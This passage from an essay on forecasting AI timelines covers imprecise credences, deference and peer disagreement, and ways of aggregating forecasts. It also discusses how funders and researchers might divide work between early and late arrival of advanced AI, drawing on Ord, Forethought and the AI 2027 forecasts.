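- Bet B: you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

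If you take both bets, you make $5 whatever the weather. A person with a precise credence will always take at least one, because A has a positive expected value below 60% and B has one above 40%. Across your range, A's expected value runs from −$5 to $12.50, and B's from −$7.50 to $10. If you may turn down any bet that looks bad at some credence in your range, you may turn down both and pass up a certain $5, which Elga considers absurd.

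You could avoid this by betting as if your credence were 45%, the middle of the range. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to you, and if the evidence can't support a credence of exactly 45%, it is hard to see how it could support that exact price. Elga also considers a rule under which turning down A narrows your credence to between 60% and 80%, so that you will accept B. That rule implies that turning down a bet, or putting on a raincoat, should make you more confident of rain.

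You might instead plan to accept B if you turn down A, or say that turning down both is irrational even though turning down either one alone is fine. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. When she considers B, its possible payoffs are the same whether she turned down A a minute ago or never heard of it, so rationality can't require her to accept B in one case and not in the other.

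In a correction published two years later, *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) accepts that his argument fails against the cautious rule if you look ahead to your choice about B. If you take A, you will then take B, because both together guarantee $5 while A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5. If you turn down A, you will turn down B too and end up with nothing. So you take A. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, go further and argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a rule that merely permits turning down both bets is legitimate. Such a rule is easier to accept when the options are projects whose merits are hard to compare than when someone is turning down free money.

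The dispute matters to effective altruists because DiGiovanni argues that imprecise credences about the far future may leave them with no impartial reason to prefer one action over another. A post on their forum with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, endorses Elga's conclusion and therefore dismisses this worry. After the correction, Elga's argument alone isn't enough to justify dismissing it.

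### What imprecision costs

The cautious rule is strange in its own way, because it can require people to pay to avoid relevant information, as Elga also mentions. An example adapted from the philosopher Roger White shows how. An insider at an AI company knows whether its new model passed a secret test, and your credence that it did runs from 10% to 60%. The insider covers up the markings on a fair coin, then writes the true answer, "passed" or "failed", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. You own a ticket that pays $100 if the coin lands heads. Before you look at the coin, the ticket is worth $50 to you.

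If you see "passed", the coin landed heads only if the model really passed, so your credence in heads runs from 10% to 60%. If you see "failed", it runs from 40% to 90%. Either way, a precise 50% has become a range, an effect philosophers call dilation. Suppose someone will offer you $45 for the ticket after the toss. If you look at the coin, the ticket's lowest expected value will be $10 or $40, so you will sell. If you don't look, you will keep a ticket you value at $50. You should therefore be willing to pay almost $5 not to see the coin.

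A wide enough range also prevents learning. If your credence in AGI by 2035 ranges from 0 to 100%, it will still range from 0 to 100% after you apply Bayes' rule to any evidence short of proof. By contrast, a person who started with an even spread over the chance of heads for titotal's coin learned a good deal from three tosses. Defenders of imprecision can answer that nobody needs to start from complete ignorance, and that a range of 10% to 60% does shift with evidence. But they then have to explain why they exclude the extreme credences, much as a person with a precise credence has to justify their prior.

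Imprecise forecasts are also hard to score. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use an earlier theorem to show that such forecasts have no strictly proper scoring rule, which is a rule under which only an honest report does best. They conclude that Joyce can't keep both imprecise credences and the view that accuracy is what makes credences rational. Forecasters who give ranges for AGI can still take part in tournaments by adding a single number. DiGiovanni accepts that a person who has to name one may have a best guess, but denies that they must therefore believe it.

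## Other people's credences

Anyone with a best guess about when AGI will arrive has to decide how much weight to give people who disagree. Suppose you have read the main arguments and give AGI by 2035 a 20% probability. You then learn that three people who have studied the question as carefully as you each give it 50%. If you weight all four opinions equally, your all-things-considered view is 42.5%. Your independent impression is still 20%, the probability you would give if you ignored the fact that others disagree.

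An impression can be independent even if other people's arguments persuaded you, as long as you give no weight to the mere fact that they hold their opinions. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Independent impression*, readers of the blog Overcoming Bias were looking for a name for this idea in 2008, and Yudkowsky suggested the one now in use. A year later, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that it's hard to say whether something you looked up in an encyclopedia is your own impression or a belief you took from someone else. Opinions about AI often have this problem, because few people have run the experiments they rely on.

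### Counting one opinion many times

Suppose your odds of AGI by 2035 are 1 to 4, and you think a careful person is twice as likely to call it probable if it is coming by then as if it isn't. Five people tell you it is probable. If they each worked it out separately, your odds should rise by a factor of 32, to 8 to 1, or 89%. If four of them are repeating the fifth, your odds should only double, to 1 to 2, or 33%. When people report only their all-things-considered views, you can't tell which case you are in. You may also count your own opinion as new evidence, if the person you are moving toward had already moved toward you.

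*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022) raises the suspicion that everything people in the community knew about timelines came from the same ten or so people. Hearing the same dates repeatedly could then make people too sure of them. One reader recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI was about to reach some threshold. Almost none of them could explain why, though a couple said they had heard it from smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. About a year later Hassabis turned out to be right, but the dozen forecasts were probably closer to one independent forecast than to twelve.

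The date in *AI 2027* followed Kokotajlo's view and was not a compromise among the co-authors, as one of them explained in the forum discussion of Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Their joint authorship is therefore not evidence that each of them independently favored 2027.

The surest way to find out how much a credence relies on deference is to ask the speaker how they got it. Clarke's examples of good answers include saying that you simply follow Cotra, because she seems to have thought about the question more than anyone else, and saying that you spent 30 minutes putting your own numbers into Cotra's model and got a median of 2030. A forecaster in the discussion of Ord's essay gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and added that these numbers were close to a view without deference. Deferring to others would make the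 forecaster's distribution a bit wider and the median later, but would also raise the probability of very early dates.

Labels are of limited help in judging how much a forecaster deferred to others. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland calls his forecast "all-things-considered" mainly to distinguish his own opinion from his group's model output, so the label doesn't show how far he moved toward people like Erdil. It is safest to assume that an unexplained number includes some deference, especially if the forecaster could see a published median before giving it.

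### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have argued about how far you should move your credence toward that of an epistemic peer, someone as well informed and as good at reasoning as you are. In an example from David Christensen, you and a friend each work out in your heads each person's share of a restaurant bill. You get $43 and your friend gets $45. You have been right equally often in the past, so it seems you should be no more confident in $43 than in $45.

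Adam Elga generalized this in 2007 as the equal weight view. On this view, when you disagree with someone, your credence that you are right should be the same as it was before you thought about the question, when you considered how likely you were to be right if the two of you disagreed. With a peer, that credence is 50%, unless something about the circumstances of the disagreement favors one of you. Elga supports this by imagining that you and a friend judge the winners of a long series of close horse races. If you could favor your own judgment whenever you disagreed, you could conclude after a hundred disagreements that you were the better judge, without ever checking a result.

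Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of AGI by 2035. Kate reads it correctly and says 20%, while Leo misreads it and says 80%. If both move to 50%, Kate has given up a correct judgment because Leo made a mistake. Kelly thinks she may stand by her reading, or at least should move less than Leo. Leo will also believe that he read the evidence correctly, but Kelly thinks this shows only that people can be wrong about what their evidence supports. Kelly later accepted that a peer's opinion is some evidence, and that the opinions of many independent peers can outweigh everything else.

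Kelly seems right about what an ideal judge would say of Kate and Leo, but his view gives little help to someone who doesn't know which of them they are. The equal weight view does help, provided you can tell who your peers are, which is difficult for AI timelines. Elga noticed this problem in moral disputes. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, so each has reason to think the other is generally unreliable on the subject. Kokotajlo and Erdil are in a similar position, because they disagree about both when AGI will arrive and what would follow from automating AI research.

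Christensen would not let either of them use those related disagreements to dismiss the other, because he thinks you have to judge the other person's reliability on grounds independent of the dispute. For AI timelines, those grounds include how long each has worked on the subject and how accurate their earlier forecasts were. These grounds don't clearly favor one side, since nobody has a track record of forecasting the arrival of AGI itself.

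### Ord's argument from disagreement

Ord's essay, which Forethought published in March 2026, applies this kind of reasoning to timelines. Smart and informed people have disagreed for years about when transformative AI will arrive. Anyone who confines its arrival to a narrow range of years is assigning very little probability to their peers seeing things more clearly, "when that actually happens half the time". Ord concludes that everyone should have a broad distribution and adds that many of the experts already do.

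Forecasters do disagree, though some of the apparent disagreement comes from forecasting different milestones. The disagreement has also shrunk, as Ord notes that since 2023 Kokotajlo has moved his distribution later and Erdil has moved his earlier.

The claim that peers are right half the time is more doubtful. It is true by definition if two forecasters are equals, but Ord gives little reason to think they are. He says that they come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge. This is a reason not to rank them confidently, which is weaker than a reason to rank them equally. But his conclusion needs only the weaker claim, because a person can give colleagues much less than half the weight and still end up with a broad distribution.

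A bigger problem is that forecasters' views may not be independent. If most forecasters have learned from the same few people, the number of people in each camp is weak evidence. Their distributions may also be wide partly because they defer to others. If Kokotajlo's long tail already allows for Erdil being right, combining their two distributions counts Erdil's view twice.

Disagreement doesn't always call for more uncertainty, either. Suppose two people separately measure a field as 95 and 105 meters, each with a typical error of 10 meters. Averaging their results gives 100 meters with a typical error of about 7, so they should become more certain. If AI forecasters held separate evidence in this way, combining it might narrow the distribution. But they have read one another's arguments for years and still disagree, which suggests that they differ mainly in how they interpret shared evidence.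 In that case at most one interpretation is roughly right, and Ord's advice is sound.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Two inspectors look at the wiring in your house. One puts the chance of a fire this year at 1% and the other at 50%. The simple average is 25.5%. Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the two odds together and taking the square root:

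√(1/99 × 1/1) ≈ 0.10

Odds of 0.10 to 1 are a probability of about 9%.

The average is correct if one inspector is right and you have no idea which. Among 1,000 houses like yours, 500 would have a 1% risk and 500 a 50% risk, so you should expect 255 fires. But averaging almost ignores how low a low estimate is. If the first inspector had said one in a billion, the average would still be about 25%. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a LessWrong essay that defends the average, gives the example of a lottery ticket that nine people say has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth says has a 1 in 10 chance. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying.

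The geometric mean also fits well with Bayes' rule. Suppose both inspectors agree that a flickering light is three times as probable if there is going to be a fire, and the light flickers. You get 23% whether you combine their odds before or after updating on the flicker. With the simple average, you get 39% if the inspectors update first and 51% if you combine first. A defender of averaging can answer that the flicker is also evidence about the inspectors. The pessimist thought a flicker about twice as likely as the optimist did, so the pessimist should now get about two thirds of the weight, which gives 51% in either order.

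Tests on real questions favor the geometric mean. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared methods on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean had better Brier scores than the average or the median. On 847 Metaculus questions, its Brier score was 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the average. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved both methods by about twice that difference. These forecasters had mostly considered the same news, and each tried to account for everything. The situation is different when the forecasts come from two rival theories, one of which is true.

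Neither method works when people have separate evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who both start at 50%, collect independent evidence and arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence favors "no" by 3 to 1, so together the evidence favors "no" by 9 to 1, and the combined estimate should be 10%, lower than either expert's. If they had instead started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined estimate should be 50%.

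For many disagreements about timelines, it hardly matters whether we average the probabilities or take the geometric mean of the odds. Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives roughly 50%. Their average is 35%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 33%. The choice of method matters when someone's probability is very small.

### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

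The best-known argument about this in effective altruism concerned catastrophe. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a Future Fund contest, Bates estimated the risk from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Bates had asked 42 people for the probability of each of six steps leading to catastrophe. A computer then generated 5,000 forecasts, each by picking a random respondent's answer for every step and multiplying the six answers. The geometric mean of the forecasts' odds gave the 1.6%, while their simple average was 9.65%.

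The made-up forecasts are often very low because one small answer makes the whole product small. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer can't raise the product, even if it is 100%.

Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk* objected that Bates had described the forecasts as possible worlds we might live in. If each world is equally likely to be ours, the overall risk has to be the simple average of the forecasts, as with the houses. Bates weakly preferred the geometric mean but cared more about the spread. In a house with a 1% risk of fire you might do nothing, while in one with a 50% risk you would replace the wiring or sell, so it is worth finding out which house you have. This is good advice, but it doesn't support the 1.6%, because someone who has to insure the house before finding out should still use the average.

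The low figure also depended heavily on a few respondents. When Bates dropped outliers, as one reader suggested, the geometric mean rose to around 7%. Another reader thought the choice of respondents probably mattered more than the choice of average. In a 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, all 44 who answered gave more than 1.6%, as did almost everyone in Bates's own survey when asked for an overall figure. A combined estimate can reasonably fall below nearly all of the individual estimates if the respondents have independent evidence pointing the same way, but Bates didn't argue that they did.

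### Mixing distributions over years

Another advantage of averaging probabilities for timelines is that the results still add up to 100% across all dates. Suppose three forecasters divide the future into "by 2035", "2036 to 2050" and "later or never". Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds gives 32.5% for every period, for a total of only 97.5%. You could scale each number up to 33.3%, but then your credence in AGI by 2035 would rise merely because someone had also asked you about the other periods.

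To mix whole distributions, average the forecasters' probabilities at each date. Ord thinks one could do much worse than mixing the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil for the automation of remote work, whose medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away. The table simplifies their curves by giving each a constant hazard:

| Distribution | 10% within | 50% within | 90% within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 4 years | 0.6 years | 4 years | 13 years |
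| Median of 13 years | 2 years | 13 years | 43 years |
| Median of 40 years | 6 years | 40 years | 133 years |
| Equal mixture | 1.3 years | 11.5 years | 73 years |
| Average of the three dates | 2.9 years | 19 years | 63 years |

The last row shows the common mistake of averaging the years instead of the probabilities. This makes early arrival look less likely than it is in the mixture. The mistake is worse when forecasts don't overlap. If one person is sure of the 2020s and another of the 2060s, averaging their dates gives the 2040s, which both of them rule out.

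Mixing the forecasts would narrow the distribution of the person with the 40-year median. The person with the 4-year median would have to change the most, even if they trusted their own judgment much more than the others'. If they gave their own forecast 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, their median would move only from 4 years to about 7, but their 90% date would go from 13 years to 49. So Ord's conclusion holds even if the forecasters aren't equally reliable.

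The weights should change as time passes. If the milestone hasn't arrived after ten years, someone who started with equal weights should give 11% to the forecaster with the 4-year median and 52% to the one with the 40-year median, because the second forecaster considered such a long wait much more probable.

### Whom to defer to

In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) reports a survey in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong said whom they deferred to most. The most common answers were themselves and Cotra. Clarke had expected fewer people to name themselves, and suggested that people with their own views were keener to respond because having one's own views is admired. One reader admitted that even opinions that felt independent owed a lot to hearing Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates. A commenter on Clarke's earlier post had warned that people may think someone's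 technical reasons convinced them when they really trusted the person and used the reasons as an excuse.

The fiercest dispute about deference concerned Yudkowsky, who in 2022 was writing as though AI were almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that people shouldn't give his estimates more weight than those of anyone else who was smart and had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel gave examples of what he considered overconfidence by Yudkowsky. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably cause extinction. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers making the breakthrough in a basement, with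 little computing power. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked these examples and said a full review would reflect better on Yudkowsky.

The main critic in the comments replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records had mostly avoided making large claims. He argued that deference is most useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had done extremely well by that standard, since the community had spent a decade moving toward his views. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident and that people should allow for it. He also warned that judging people by their records favors those who report all-things-considered views over those who state their own. People would then defer to others who were also deferring, while original thinkers lost influence.

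Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker doesn't necessarily have unusually reliable credences. The first person to take an idea seriously may have been early because they were too confident. He later conceded that he hadn't properly weighed Yudkowsky's record against his long experience, and that he should have explained how he chose the examples.

Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. Someone choosing what to read in 2005 would have done well to follow Yudkowsky, but would have been wrong by many years if they had also copied his date for human-level AI. Garfinkel's question is the relevant one for a timeline, because a timeline is a set of credences.

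There is also a case for acting on your own impression. In a comment on *Independent impressions*, a 2021 post by Michael Aird, a reader argues that if everyone acts on a similar all-things-considered view, the community may put too much work into the most likely scenario. If people instead act on their own impressions, their projects will be spread roughly as their opinions are, provided those impressions are independent.

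### Who becomes a forecaster

People who spend years forecasting AI usually started because they already thought it was important. Suppose 1,000 informed people are evenly divided over whether AGI is likely by 2035. If 10% of those who think so go to work on AI forecasting, and only 1% of the others do, the field will have 50 believers and 5 doubters. A poll of these specialists would find 91% agreement that AGI is likely by 2035, compared with 50% among all 1,000 informed people.

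The commenter who warned about disguised trust compares this to asking string theorists whether string theory is true, or philosophers of religion whether God exists. About 70% of philosophers of religion lean toward theism, compared with 16% of philosophers in general. This kind of selection makes the specialists' agreement weaker evidence than it looks, though they may still be right, since they may know something the others don't. The arguments that reach a newcomer are selected in a similar way, because people mostly repeat the ones they find convincing.

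Communities can also defer too little. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, replying to Clarke, described "anti-deference", in which people treat a skeptic such as Gary Marcus as so unreliable that his doubts make them expect AGI sooner. They may also ignore whole fields with few members in the community, such as cognitive science or the history of technology.

One partial remedy is to pay extra attention to people who changed their minds. Garfinkel mentions Karnofsky, who publicly dismissed AI risk, later came to take it seriously, and then wrote about why he had been wrong. His later opinion can't be explained by his having entered the subject already believing in the risk. The same goes for a forecaster who became known for predicting early dates and then moved to later ones.

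## Acting on a distribution over years

Someone who has settled on a distribution still has to choose what to work on or fund. A project may be worth a lot if advanced AI arrives in one period and nothing if it arrives in another. The standard method is to estimate what the project would achieve in each case, multiply each estimate by the probability of that period, and add the results.

Ord's division of Kokotajlo's lopsided distribution into US presidential terms makes a good example. Suppose an organization can afford only one of three projects, with these invented values:

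| Project | Current term (28%) | Term from 2029 (35%) | Term from 2033 (13%) | Later (24%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting policy for the next administration | 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 37.6 |
| Emergency planning | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 50.5 |
| Training students | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 54.5 |

If the organization plans only for the most likely term, it will draft policy for the next administration. That is the worst of the three choices, because there is a 65% chance that AI arrives in another period, in which case the work would achieve little or nothing. Planning for Kokotajlo's median year, 2030, leads to the same mistake, since 2030 falls in the same term.

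These probabilities date from early 2026. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave the same milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If the organization raised the current term to 60% and shrank the others in proportion, emergency planning would be worth about 73 and training students about 30. (An organization with a range of credences would also need one of the decision rules for imprecise credences.)

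Ord describes two ways policymakers misuse a broad distribution. A minister may hear that many dates are credible and pick the one they like. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find that credible. Other policymakers may wait for the uncertainty to clear up, but it probably won't until the events have begun, and by then only blunt, hurried responses will be possible.

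### Dividing a budget between early and late arrival

Most organizations can divide their money between projects. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) considers problems whose difficulty is unknown to within several powers of ten. The chance of solving such a problem should rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Going from $1 million to $2 million then helps as much as going from $10 million to $20 million, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent.

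Suppose AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late, and early work is twice as effective. This means that doubling the early budget adds twice as many percentage points to the chance of success, if AI arrives early, as doubling the late budget does if AI arrives late. If x is the share of the budget for early arrival, the organization should maximize

0.3 × 2 × ln(x) + 0.7 × 1 × ln(1 − x)

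At the best split, moving a dollar from one side to the other gains nothing, so

0.6 / x = 0.7 / (1 − x)

This gives x = 0.6/1.3, so about 46% goes to early arrival and 54% to late arrival. In general, each period's share should be proportional to its probability times its leverage, which is how much a given percentage increase in work would achieve if AI arrived then.

The best split depends on what "twice as effective" means. If an early dollar merely bought twice as much research as a late one, the best split would be 30% and 70%. Doubling the research replaces ln(x) with ln(2x), which equals ln(2) + ln(x), and the extra ln(2) is the same however the organization divides its budget.

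A roughly correct split is nearly as good as the best one. If the organization chose 30% and 70% instead of 46% and 54%, it would lose as much as if it had thrown away about 6% of its budget. If it chose 5% and 95%, it would lose the equivalent of about half. So it doesn't need precise probabilities, but it would lose a lot by being nearly certain of the wrong period. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, found something similar with a more detailed model. A funder that went from being nearly certain of medium timelines to being nearly certain of short ones could achieve 40% more by changing its spending plan, and one that went from short to medium could achieve 20% more.

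The logarithmic rule fails if small amounts of work achieve nothing. If solving either problem would take at least 60% of the budget, a split of 46% and 54% would solve neither, and the organization should put everything into one. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) allow for this with an S-shaped curve, on which the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. They multiply the probability that AGI arrives in each year by the chance of success in that year, add up the results, and look for the spending plan with the highest total.

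Their best guesses were that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year, when the actual rate was at most 3%. The top of the range assumed a median AGI arrival date of 2030 and a hard problem. Saving for a late arrival was only occasionally the better choice for funders who expected AGI soon. One such case was a problem with a low chance of success now but a much higher chance after a few decades of preparation.

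### Where an extra person should go

The 46% and 54% describe how a whole field should divide its work, but an individual should look at how the field is already divided. Suppose 60 researchers are preparing for early arrival and 40 for late arrival. With the same numbers as before, one more researcher adds 0.6/60, or 0.010, on the early side and 0.7/40, or 0.0175, on the late side. The new researcher should therefore prepare for late arrival, even though early work is twice as effective.

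Ord reasons in much the same way. He wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to hedge against early arrival. But he thinks the professionals already working on making advanced AI go well are hedging strongly, and may even be betting on early arrival. He admits it is hard to know what everyone is working on. At least one reader of his essay thought the community was still not hedging enough.

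The choice of which timelines to work on also depends on how many people will join the field later. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for rough estimates comparing AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. By their median answers, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival and work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, but the late problem would receive 10 times as many resources before anyone needed a solution. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as one on late arrival.

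He also tried assuming that work done now attracts more workers later. Work on late arrival then came out about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. The answers varied so much that using a different researcher's estimates could reverse the conclusion.

### Ord's case for slow-paying work

Some of the most valuable projects take years to produce results, such as founding a research field, completing a PhD or building an organization. In 2009 Ord helped to launch Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago Allan Dafoe told Ord he was trying to found a field called AI governance, which Ord hadn't heard of. It now has hundreds of practitioners. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord recommended that people concerned about existential risk spend the next decade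 partly on growth and on working out which direction to take.

A book takes about five years to have a real impact, counting the time to plan, write and publish it and for readers to act on it. Ord gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, though he used to think it was too late to write another one. If a person's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, he guesses it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

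The 80% figure depends directly on the credence. Someone who sees a 50% chance that AI will make the book useless within five years should halve the value they assign to it. Someone who accepts the top of Lifland and colleagues' November range, 65% before 2028, should cut that value by at least 65%, because a book begun now would come out later than that.

### The reply from leverage

In the leading reply to Ord's essay, a commenter agrees that distributions should be broad but argues that most people should still focus on scenarios where AI arrives early. The commenter argues that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and that it is easier to design useful work for a world that still looks like today's. The commenter also thinks that early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce, and that people think more practically about events that are near.

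Ord agrees that current neglect is a reason to work early, and that the world will change. By 2035 there may be different leading AI companies, China may have caught up in chips, and the public may feel very differently about AI. He concludes that people should be more open to approaches that wouldn't work today, while the commenter concludes that any preparation for 2035 is harder.

The two also have different credences. Ord gives transformative AI 20% within five years, and the commenter gives full automation of AI research 50%. These milestones are different, which may account for some of the gap. The allocation rule shows how much each disagreement matters, by giving the share of work that should go to arrival within five years:

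| Chance of arrival within five years | If early work is as effective as late work | If early work is three times as effective |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |

With Ord's 20% probability of early arrival, preparing for it deserves more than half the work only if that work has more than four times the leverage of preparing for later arrival. With the commenter's 50%, any advantage in leverage is enough. So people who agree about leverage could still disagree about what most of the community should do.

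Work aimed at early arrival and work aimed at late arrival also differ in how useful they are if the timing is wrong. The commenter expects early work to remain fairly useful if AI arrives late, and late work to be less useful if AI arrives early. Suppose early work is worth 100 if AI arrives early and 60 if it arrives late, while late work is worth 100 if AI arrives late and 10 if it arrives early. Even with only a 30% chance of early arrival, their expected values are almost the same, at 72 for early work and 73 for late work. A safety technique for current models might stay useful if AI arrives late, but an emergency plan built around today's companies and officials probably wouldn't.

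Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note published two months before Ord's essay, argues that leverage depends on who is acting and what they want to achieve. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves is better. Its two authors estimated the value of that future if full automation of AI research arrives by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. One put it 29% higher for 2035 than for 2027, and the other 54% higher, mainly because a sudden early arrival makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. Both rated 2045 below 2035, largely because they expect China to have more influence by then.

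Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario therefore has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet this condition. Funders may not, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars well at short notice, so Forethought suggests they focus on 2035. It tentatively suggests that people who want to improve a future without a takeover focus on 2045, because a takeover would make their work useless and is less likely on longer timelines.

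The authors warn that they could easily have judged 2027 the most valuable year had they made the estimates on another day. But the distinction between kinds of work still holds, so a researcher and a donor with identical timelines could reasonably prepare for different years. The commenter partly agrees. They are most sympathetic to the counterargument that work on improving the future has more leverage if AI arrives late, but they are unconvinced by it.

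### What happened to AI 2027

People who plan with a distribution often have to explain it to people who will remember only one year. The title *AI 2027* gives a year without the uncertainty around it. When the scenario came out, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the team had kept Kokotajlo's most likely year, though his median was already later, partly because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance of things going at least that fast.

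In January 2026 several newspapers reported that forecasters at the AI Futures Project had changed their minds. *Inc* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The group objected that none of its members had ever been confident of that year. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, but some newspapers compared the new median with the old most likely year, 2027, which made the change look about a year bigger than it was. The same newspapers credited Kokotajlo with a date that the group's website had calculated from Lifland's inputs. The group admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently.

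One reader of Ord's essay thought the scenario should have used a year between 2028 and 2030, to protect its authors from ridicule if 2027 passed uneventfully. Another answered that it can be prudent to warn people about a serious risk that may come sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. This is a good reason to write about an early year, but it doesn't justify leaving that year's probability out of the title or subtitle.

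The group titled its November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but its forecasts in the text are more careful. It considers a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, but puts AI that beats top experts only in the 35–65% range. Even Tadepalli, a careful critic, quoted that range and then wrote, "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." If superintelligence doesn't arrive that year, many people will conclude that the group was wrong twice, although an event with a 35% chance should fail to happen about two times in three.

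### Leading with the year of 10% probability

*AI Risk timelines* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes replacing the median in headlines with the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. It argues that when everyone's life is at stake, the 10% year should be the deadline for preventing a catastrophe, and that prevention requires a global treaty. It adapts an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asking what humanity would do if aliens had a 10% chance of landing this year.

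The post is right that the median year is a bad deadline, since anyone who finishes preparing then has a 50% chance of being too late. But the right threshold for a precaution depends on its cost and the damage it would prevent, so it won't always be 10%. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage, it is worth buying at any probability above 2%, so it should be in place by the year when the cumulative probability reaches 2%. If it takes five years to put in place, work has to start five years before that.

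The post took its 10% for 2026 from an aggregate of public forecasts. A commenter objected that some of the underlying questions were about passing a Turing test, passing a school mathematics exam and playing an old video game, which a harmless system might manage. The author replied that a single system able to do all three would be general enough to automate AI research. For a headline, the commenter has the stronger point, because readers will assume the 10% refers to dangerous AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to basing a treaty on such a number.

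A headline giving AGI a 10% chance of arriving this year will also usually look like a false alarm. If the chance stays at 10%, the same warning applies every year until AGI arrives. There is a 35% chance that ten such warnings in a row will pass without AGI, even though each was correct, and by then few people would be listening. Adding each time that there is a 90% chance AGI won't arrive this year makes the warning less dramatic but easier to repeat.

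Giving two dates avoids some of these problems. When a reader asked how to explain timelines to friends who don't think in distributions, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI's arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another reader proposed giving the 25%, 50% and 75% points, as American colleges do with applicants' test scores. The first reader thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of people.

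A report also has to state the forecast's conditions, because different decisions need forecasts with different conditions. A legislator deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what would happen without a slowdown, so the no-slowdown forecasts by Lifland and colleagues are useful for that decision. A student deciding whether to begin a five-year PhD needs a probability that accounts for the chance that legislators will slow AI down.
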